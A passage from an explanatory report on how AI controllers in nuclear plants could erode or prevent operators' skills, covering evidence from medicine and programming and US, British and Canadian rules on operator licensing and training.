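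This study also had problems. The researchers matched patients on known characteristics, but doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the group examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, which answers two critics, Okumura attributes the difference mainly to characteristics the study had not measured. Okumura also concedes that the researchers could not easily separate the direct effect of AI from skills doctors had learned by using it, since the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

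The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore too mixed to support a confident claim that a few months with AI destroys experts' skills. It still gives plants a reason to measure operators' unaided performance early, because attention could drop within weeks, long before anyone would expect operators to forget how to do their work.

### Skills that people never acquire

All the doctors in these studies could examine a bowel before they had AI, and the pilots had learned to fly by hand. An operator who joins a plant after the AI arrives may never learn the equivalent skill. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a perspective article without new data, calls this "never-skilling", as distinct from deskilling. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised the same concern about trainee doctors in a letter printed beside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, saying that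 trainees might learn to look for the AI's marks instead of polyps.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the problem in computer programmers. They recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

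The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, an effect size of about 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than about 77 percent of those who worked alone. The AI group was not statistically significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI probably got better at this because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them. This is the skill that a supervisor of AI most needs, and people who used AI had fewer chances to learn it because their work went more smoothly.

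Results also varied with how people used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
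| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start. Still, the pattern suggests that a plant would not have to ban trainees from using AI. An instructor could ask them to diagnose a simulated fault before they see the AI's answer, then explain any difference between the two answers.

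Even experienced programmers learned less with AI when the material was new to them. More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and the average score was lower with AI at every level of experience. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts can rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field. A veteran operator who moves to a new type of reactor could therefore fail to learn the new plant, despite excellent general skills, if an AI ran much of it from the first day.

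Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that under task-limited training, where a plant teaches new operators only their own tasks, many would not absorb the rest by watching the AI work, even if they could question it. The plant will probably have to deliberately teach whatever it wants operators to know about the AI's functions. The experiment does not show that operators need that knowledge. It also did not measure what people remembered later, because the quiz came straight after the tasks. Participants were told to work as fast as possible and were paid a flat fee, whereas a trainee operator has months of study and an examination to pass.

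Operators who have lost a skill need different training from those who never learned it. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a short refresher may be enough for someone who used to run the process manually, but it would be much too short for someone who never did.

Never having learned a skill is also harder to detect than losing one. A plant can compare a veteran's unaided performance with an earlier score, but an operator trained after the AI was installed has no earlier score. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says more generally that the records organisations keep as they adopt AI reveal much more about how people use the abilities they already have than about whether new people are developing them. It does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale. A plant could test new operators with the AI off and compare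 their results with a fixed standard and with those of colleagues who qualified before it was installed.

### How far the results carry over to reactors

Operators would usually get less manual practice than the people in these studies. After they started using AI, the Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without it, or about 34 each in three months. Airline pilots must take off and land about once a month on average. A reactor crew may perform a start-up only once in nine years, and would lose even that practice if an AI ran the start-up. This suggests that skill loss could be worse in reactors. But conventional controllers already make most of the routine adjustments at full power, so an AI would take over little manual work there. Any additional loss would probably affect start-ups, deliberate power changes and diagnosis.

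A pilot who takes over close to the ground has to fly accurately within seconds, while reactor crews often have minutes or hours because automatic protection acts first. Operators can therefore be somewhat clumsy at first, so lost handling skill is less dangerous for them than for pilots. But they need to use the extra time to work out what is wrong, and the studies of pilots suggest that this kind of thinking fades sooner than handling skill. In a fast event such as the loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse, operators have little time to correct clumsy actions or diagnose the problem.

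Written procedures should make reactor operators less vulnerable to skill loss than the doctors. A doctor searching for a polyp has no instructions for where to find it, so a lapse in attention leads directly to a missed polyp. A reactor crew can carry out an emergency step by reading it, without having remembered it. Procedures help most with foreseen events that the crew has already recognised. They help much less when an AI fails silently, because nobody opens a procedure for a fault they have not noticed. The crew then depends on noticing the fault, much as the doctor depends on noticing the polyp on the screen.

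Reactor crews also practise on simulators more often than pilots do. US operators commonly have a training week every five or six weeks, partly on a simulator, while airline pilots typically have simulator training once or twice a year. The colonoscopy studies included no regular simulator practice. Skills that crews practise this often should last better than the pilot and doctor studies imply, provided the crews practise without the AI.

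Telling operators to work without AI may not be enough. In early trials of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and a quarter still did after a stricter warning. A simulator instructor can switch the system off. Doing this without notice in some sessions would also be useful, because operators who know they will be working without AI may pay more attention than on an ordinary shift.

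## Licensing rules on what operators must know and practise

A US plant can't decide on its own how much its operators must know, though it can choose whether to switch off an AI during training. Federal rules set the subjects of the licence examination, the number of shifts an operator must work and the frequency of retesting. Together they require something close to full plant knowledge. But the rules also require plants to base training on the tasks people perform, so training could become narrower as machines take over those tasks. The NRC has been rewriting much of this framework in 2026.

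### Who may move the controls

The basic rules are in section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.54). Only licensed operators and senior operators may manipulate the controls, with a few exceptions, such as trainees working under a licensed operator's direction. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or slow down. The licensed operator at the controls must know about and consent to the use of any other equipment that could affect power. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and a senior operator must be in the control room.

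These rules restrict only people. An automatic controller that moves control rods needs no licence because it counts as part of the plant, and the owner has to justify its design. The NRC would presumably treat an AI controller the same way. If so, an AI could take over most of an operator's work without any change to the rule on who may manipulate the controls, although the operator would still have to be present.

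The same section also allows a plant to depart from the conditions of its licence in an emergency, if immediate action is needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect them equally well is apparent. At least one licensed senior operator has to approve the departure. Someone who knew only a few assigned tasks would have little basis for approving it, because the decision arises when the approved rules no longer fit the situation. This is probably the existing rule that is hardest to reconcile with task-limited knowledge, though it applies to senior operators and not to the whole crew.

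### What the examination covers

Part 55 of the same title governs operators' licences. The written examination samples fourteen subjects, to the extent that they apply to the plant.

| Area | Subjects in the written examination |
|---|---|
| Physics | Reactor theory; heat transfer, thermodynamics and fluid mechanics |
| Reactor and cooling systems | Core design; the primary cooling system; secondary and auxiliary systems |
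| Plant behaviour | How the plant responds in steady operation and transients, and why |
| Control and protection | Reactivity controls; control and safety systems; emergency systems |
| Radiation | Shielding and containment; radiation monitoring; radiological safety; handling of radioactive materials |
| Procedures | Administrative, normal, abnormal and emergency procedures |

Senior operators also answer questions on seven more subjects, including the reasons for the plant's operating limits and how to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure. In a separate operating test, candidates must read instruments, respond to alarms, run the main systems and work as part of a control room team.

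The subject of control and safety systems includes their signals, interlocks, failure modes, and automatic and manual features. An AI that controlled the feedwater would probably fall under this heading, so operators would need to know something about how it works. Examiners can ask about the failure modes of a conventional controller because engineers have listed them, but there may be no complete list for a learned system. Examiners might instead fairly ask which measurements the AI uses, what would show that one of them was wrong, and what happens to the plant if the AI stops.

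The NRC has already changed how it tests basic theory. Candidates used to take a separate examination on generic fundamentals, such as reactor physics and the properties of steam. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of NRC slides from February, reports that the agency has moved these questions into the examination written for each site. This could encourage trainers to teach theory through the plant's own equipment, which the laboratory experiments suggest is more useful than teaching it separately. The agency has also tied the grading of mistakes in the operating test more closely to their importance for safety.

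The senior operator licence limited to fuel handling is a precedent for a narrower licence. Its holders supervise changes to the core during refuelling but are not qualified to run the reactor at power. This works because refuelling has a clear beginning and end, and someone else is responsible for the rest of the plant. An AI-assisted operator at a running reactor would find it harder to tell where the task ends, because a fault in another system could become part of it at any moment.

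### How much practice keeps a licence active

An operator at a power reactor must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a tour of the plant, before standing watch alone again.

The minimum-shift rule counts time spent in a licensed position, regardless of what the operator did. At a plant running steadily at full power, an operator could keep a licence active with twenty twelve-hour shifts a year and never move a control rod. The landing minimum for US airline pilots has the same weakness. The rule helps operators stay familiar with the control room and current conditions, but it would not preserve their manual skill at a task an AI had taken over.

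Requalification does more to protect those skills. Each training cycle lasts no more than two years and includes a comprehensive written examination, and operators take an operating test every year. Part 55 lists more than two dozen manoeuvres and faults to practise at the plant or on a simulator. Operators must do about a dozen of them every year, including controlling the steam generators or feedwater by hand during start-up and shutdown. Every two years they must also practise responding to a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity.

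Part 55 allows the NRC to approve a programme based on a plant's own analysis of the job in place of that list, and US power plants generally use this option. It lets them spend time on what their crews need most, but whether operators must keep practising manual control then depends on how each plant analyses the job. The list, if applied strictly, would require them to keep practising manual feedwater control however reliable an AI became at it.

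### From a list of tasks to a course

In the systems approach to training set out in Part 55, a plant analyses the job, writes learning objectives from that analysis, designs and delivers training to meet them, tests trainees against them, and revises the training according to how people perform at work. Another rule, 10 CFR 50.120, requires the same approach for nine other groups of staff, including field operators and maintenance technicians.

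Under this approach, a trainer who wants to add a subject has to show which task it helps with. This makes the course less likely to fill up with theory that nobody uses, which is what operators complained about in engineering degrees. But when a task is dropped from the list, the reason for teaching the related knowledge can go with it.

The NRC's draft *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, dated July 2026, sets out how the agency's staff should judge training programmes. In a traditional analysis, a task has one action and one object, a definite start and finish, a short duration, and an observable, measurable result. This definition covers opening a valve but not monitoring an automatic system for twelve hours, though monitoring may be the most important work an operator does on a night shift.

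The NRC warns that with more automation, the traditional definition may produce a task list too short to capture everything operators need to know. It recommends also analysing the mental side of the job, and focusing assessment on operators' understanding of how automated systems are doing their tasks. For a system that runs without operators, the task list might include monitoring it, interpreting its output or operating it manually.

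The choice between these entries greatly affects training. Suppose an AI takes over feedwater control at low power. Cold feedwater entering a steam generator collapses some of the steam bubbles, so the water level can fall at first even though more water is going in. An operator controlling the level by hand has to know this, or they may keep adding water and overfill the steam generator.

| Entry on the task list after the AI takes over | What the operator would have to learn |
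|---|---|
| None, because the AI does the work | Nothing about feedwater control |
| Monitor the operation of the feedwater system | Normal levels and flows, why the level first moves the wrong way, signs of a fault, and when to stop or hand over |
| Operate the feedwater system in manual | All of this, plus enough regular practice to hold the level by hand |

In this invented example, the second entry corresponds roughly to task-limited knowledge. It still includes some physics, because an operator who didn't know about the initial drop in level might stop an AI that was working correctly. Full plant knowledge would also cover how the feedwater affects the reactor, the turbine and the electrical systems.

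The NRC does not leave theory entirely to the analysis. According to the draft, an operator's task list should cover, at a minimum:

- reactor theory, thermodynamics and the chemistry of the design
- plant systems and components
- control of reactivity
- radiation safety
- normal, abnormal and emergency operations
- the conditions of the licence and the technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits.

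Systems important to safety belong on the list even if operators never touch them. This criterion would have covered the isolation condenser at Fukushima. However, the draft is guidance and is not binding.

Elsewhere, however, the NRC draft recommends that developers of new reactors not reuse task lists from older designs, because irrelevant tasks would lengthen the list and lead to unnecessary training. It is sensible to leave out tasks for a pump the new plant doesn't have, but riskier to leave out tasks for a function the new plant has automated, since the people drawing up the new list may never have seen the automation fail. The NRC acknowledges that even experts find it difficult to notice missing content, and suggests starting with too much detail and removing the excess later.

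Once a plant has listed its operators' tasks, it decides which ones need training, usually by rating how difficult, important and frequent each one is. Automation makes a manual task rarer, but not necessarily easier or less important. A sound rating would therefore call for more practice at taking over from an AI, in line with Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. The danger is that the plant leaves this task off the list and so never rates it.

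The last step, revising training according to performance at work, is also weak for rare failures. A plant can soon spot problems with a job its crews do every week, but if each crew takes over from a failed AI only once in 30 years, as in the earlier example, the plant will have almost no results to learn from. The NRC wants evidence that success in training leads to good performance on the job, but for these takeovers the best evidence would usually come from another simulator session.

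Under the draft, an existing plant that installs an AI controller affecting a trained task should review its training course by comparing the change with its approved task list and checking whether the conditions, standards or necessary knowledge have changed. It is less clear whether a plant would do the same when a supplier retrains the AI on new data without altering any equipment, though that change could matter more to the operator.

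### The shift technical advisor

US rules also require some engineering knowledge on the crew, but not from every operator. The shift technical advisor must have a degree or equivalent education in engineering or science, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. Under a policy the agency adopted in 1985, a plant can appoint a separate advisor or have a senior operator with the necessary education also fill the role.

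A separate advisor can check the crew's interpretation without having helped form it, as happened at H.B. Robinson when the advisor noticed valves lined up wrongly. Having a senior operator double as advisor saves a post, and that person knows the plant's current condition and is already in the room. But they have to direct the crew and question its diagnosis at the same time, so the crew loses an independent opinion.

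A plant that trained its operators only for their own tasks would rely much more on the advisor. Today's advisor adds engineering knowledge to a crew that already understands the plant. With a narrowly trained crew, the advisor might be the only one who could see that a feedwater problem had started in the electrical system. The advisor would therefore need to be there from the first minute, which the advisor at Davis-Besse was not.

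### What is changing in 2026

Most of the changes follow from an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. It required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue the final rules within eighteen months, by 23 November 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, shows several final rules planned for early 2027 instead.

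| Document | Status in October 2026 | Planned final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53, optional rules for any type of reactor | Final, published on 30 March | Done |
| Part 57, for microreactors and similar low-risk reactors | Proposed on 1 May; comments closed on 15 June | 26 January 2027 |
| General reactor licensing package | Proposed on 16 July; comments closed on 31 August | 26 February 2027 |
| Package that includes the Part 55 revision | Announced on 11 September, with 30 days for comments after publication | 31 March 2027 |

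These dates may slip again. In February, the NRC expected to propose the Part 55 revision on 22 April. By March, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed the date as 5 June, and the announcement came three months after that.

#### Part 53 and generally licensed operators

Part 53 is the first new framework for licensing US reactors since 1989, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Unveils New Reactor Licensing to Streamline Nuclear Buildout* (2026). When it proposed Part 53 in 2024, the NRC said it had written the existing rules mainly for water-cooled reactors. A developer can now use Part 53 to license a molten salt or gas-cooled design without requesting many exemptions, as Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported, but the older routes remain open.

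The rule creates a new class of generally licensed reactor operators for plants whose safety does not rely on operator action. Under the 2024 proposal, a plant would qualify only if it could meet the safety limits for the accidents in its analysis without human help and credible human errors could not disable its safety features. Operators at other Part 53 plants would still need individual licences from the NRC. The agency is extending its files of applications, examination results and medical records to cover Part 53 licences, according to PRIA's *NRC Updates Records for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Licenses*.

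Under a general licence, the NRC approves the company's programme for training and examining operators and maintaining their proficiency. Anyone who completes the programme is covered by the licence and, unlike today's operators, does not have to apply to the agency. The proposal dropped the individual federal examination for these operators, the fixed minimum crew and the requirement for senior operators. It kept continuing training and the systems approach to training. It still required someone to be responsible for the reactor at all times, with the ability to see its condition, shut it down and send people to the equipment. It replaced the shift technical advisor with a more general requirement that engineering expertise be available to the people on shift.

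The case for this is strongest where the physics of the plant makes it safe. If a small reactor shuts down and cools itself with nobody present, the public gains little from an operator who has memorised the design of every auxiliary system. The number of operators matters too. The US hopes to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, adding roughly 300 gigawatts. If all of this came from 300-megawatt reactors, each with six crews of four licensed operators, the country would need 1,000 × 6 × 4 = 24,000 more licensed operators. No one expects to build exactly this fleet, but the calculation shows why developers want smaller crews and quicker qualification.

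A plant qualifies on the basis of an analysis that covers only events somebody has thought of, but operators need broad knowledge most when that analysis is wrong. Part 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring safety features to withstand human error and by keeping a person in charge, but that person's training is based on a task list that may include little beyond watching and shutting down the reactor. Narrower training at such plants would be reasonable only after tests had confirmed that the reactor cools itself as predicted, including with some equipment out of service.

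Part 53 relaxes the requirements where accidents need no action from people. The same reasoning would not apply to an existing large reactor with a very good AI, because the actions would still be necessary even if the AI performed them. If the AI failed, somebody or something else would have to cool the fuel.

#### Part 57 and microreactors

Part 57 is for reactors whose worst accidents would do little harm outside the site. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes two main entry tests. First, an accident must not give a person at the site boundary a dose above 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. Second, the reactor may contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, partly to limit the heat its fuel produces after shutdown.

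The second test is directly relevant to what operators need to know. In a reactor with little fuel and good natural cooling, shutting down may be nearly enough to keep it safe. An operator who knows only what a particular task requires could then have a simple, safe response to any situation outside that task, which operators of large plants lack.

The NRC (2026) considered basing Part 57 on its rules for research reactors and similar facilities but chose to write a separate framework. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that Jeremy Bowen, who heads the agency's Office of Advanced Reactors, described the risk as closer to that of research and test reactors than to that of large plants. Part 55 already matches its demands on operators to the hazard. Operators at research reactors can keep a licence active with four hours of work a quarter, compared with at least 56 at a power reactor.

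But the comparison is limited, because a research reactor such as PUR-1 usually stands in a university building with its operators beside it, while a company might run dozens of identical microreactors from a distant centre. A design error or a bad software update could affect all of them at once. The NRC asked the public specifically about remote and autonomous operation, so it had not settled the question when it published the proposal. A remote operator might need to know less about each reactor's internal systems and more about communications, shared faults and how to decide which reactor to deal with first.

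NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues for the rule mainly on cost and speed, saying that "Regulatory uncertainty is capital risk". The NRC and the industry estimate savings of $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, largely from fewer exemption requests and quicker reviews. If so, Part 57 could require broader operator training, with its other provisions unchanged, and the economic case for it could still hold. The entry tests also allow an applicant to leave out accidents that it considers physically unrealistic. That avoids designing for absurd events, but people should be cautious about using the same judgement to decide what operators never need to learn.

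#### The July and September proposals

The large package of rule changes that the NRC (2026) announced on 1 July is separate from the revision of operators' licences, though the two are easy to confuse. The package would extend licence renewals from 20 to 40 years and change the rules on siting, emergency planning and quality assurance. It does not amend Part 55, and none of the 17 provisions described in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) concerns what operators must know.

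The July proposal could still affect how AI reaches the control room. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant may make some changes without prior approval, depending partly on whether they increase risk by more than a minimal amount. The proposal would let plants use calculated risk to show that an increase is small enough. That calculation would be doubtful for a learned controller because there is no method for quantifying AI failures. If a plant underestimated the increase, it might introduce the AI without an outside reviewer asking how the crew would take over.

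The package announced on 11 September amends Part 55. gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the package would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants and add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. It would also reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. Nieh said the package replaced outdated requirements with approaches based on risk and operating experience while maintaining strong safety margins.

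"Flexibility" may or may not change what operators must know. Candidates could be allowed to gain experience in more ways, or take the examination sooner, without any change to its fourteen subjects, but letting each plant choose the subjects would change them. The commission does not mention any cut in the required knowledge in its summary of the package, and the present rules remain in force until the final version takes effect. The first thing to check in the revision is whether it changes the examination subjects or the requalification list.

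The industry has a fair complaint about paperwork. In a September 2025 notice, the NRC estimated that 94 respondents spend 171,299 hours a year on Part 55 reporting and recordkeeping, or about 1,800 hours each, which is nearly a full year's work for one person. Some of this could be cut without reducing what operators know, and that might free staff to train them. But a plant would need some of the same records, such as examination results and the dates when people last practised a task, to find out whether AI was weakening its crews.

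#### Simulators

The NRC is also updating its simulator guidance. According to PRIA's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators*, the draft endorses a 2018 industry standard, and simulators used for operating tests, requalification and required practice should be complete and accurate enough for those purposes. The agency published its notice on 15 April 2026 and took comments until 15 May.

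Part 55 already requires a plant-specific simulator to reproduce the expected response of the real plant. If candidates use the simulator for their required control manipulations, its model must also match the plant's most recent core load. A similar rule for AI would require the simulator to run the same version of the controller as the plant, which would avoid the kind of mismatch that misled the crew at H.B. Robinson.

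### What regulators have said about AI

The new rules concern automation and reactor safety in general, and none specifies how much an operator must know about an AI system. The Canadian, British and American regulators addressed the question more directly in their joint 2024 paper. Their list of matters to consider when humans and AI work together includes how much people need to know about the system, how control is handed over between AI and people, and minimum qualifications, but they did not set a standard for any of these.

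The less notice an AI gives before it hands over control, the more operators need to know beforehand. A crew given ten minutes can check the plant, read the procedure and call an expert, but a crew given ten seconds must already know what the AI was doing and what to do next. A developer could therefore justify narrower training with a slower handover, provided the AI can detect its own problems in time. An AI that fails without detecting the failure gives no notice, so a minimum qualification based only on planned handovers would not cover this case.

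The NRC also commissioned the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit in Texas, to assess gaps in its regulations. The assessment, finished in 2024, lists implied manual actions and training among the areas where AI might not fit the existing rules. A manual action is implied when a rule is written on the assumption that a person will perform it but does not state this. Section 50.54 may be an example because it requires an operator "at the controls" but does not specify what that person must be able to do if an AI normally moves the controls.

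The NRC could close such a gap in two ways. It could state that either a person or a machine may perform the action, which would make AI easier to approve but could remove the operator's reason for learning the task. Or it could require that a person remain able to perform the action, which would preserve the training. For actions that cool the fuel or shut down the reactor, the second option seems the safer default unless independent conventional equipment would do the same job. NRC pages now use both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence", so a search for the agency's current position should include both terms.

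### The United Kingdom and Canada

American law is unusual in fixing so much of an operator's examination in regulations. In the United Kingdom, the ONR does not examine or license individual operators. The standard conditions of a nuclear site licence require the company running the plant to allow only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that may affect safety. The company appoints "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations where appropriate. The ONR can inspect these arrangements, and a duly authorised person may not continue in the role if the ONR notifies the company that it considers them unfit.

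A British company could therefore propose task-limited training without waiting for a national list of subjects to change, though it would have to convince the regulator that the plant was still safe. This makes it easier to fit training to a new design, but the outcome depends on how well the company understands its AI and how closely the regulator questions the company. The American list provides a minimum even when both have overlooked something.

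Canada combines parts of both systems. The CNSC certifies reactor operators and shift supervisors individually, for five years at a time, but the plants run the examinations to the commission's requirements and base their training on a systematic analysis of the job. Under the general licence in Part 53, the US delegates more than Canada does and moves closer to the British arrangement, since the NRC will approve a company's programme and let the company decide who has passed.

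The three regulators wrote their AI paper together, but the same AI system could lead to different training in each country. An American operator at an existing plant would have to learn the system's failure modes as part of the control systems covered in the examination. A British company would have to decide what counted as suitably qualified and defend that decision to the ONR. British operators could therefore know either more or less about the system than American operators, depending on their company's analysis.
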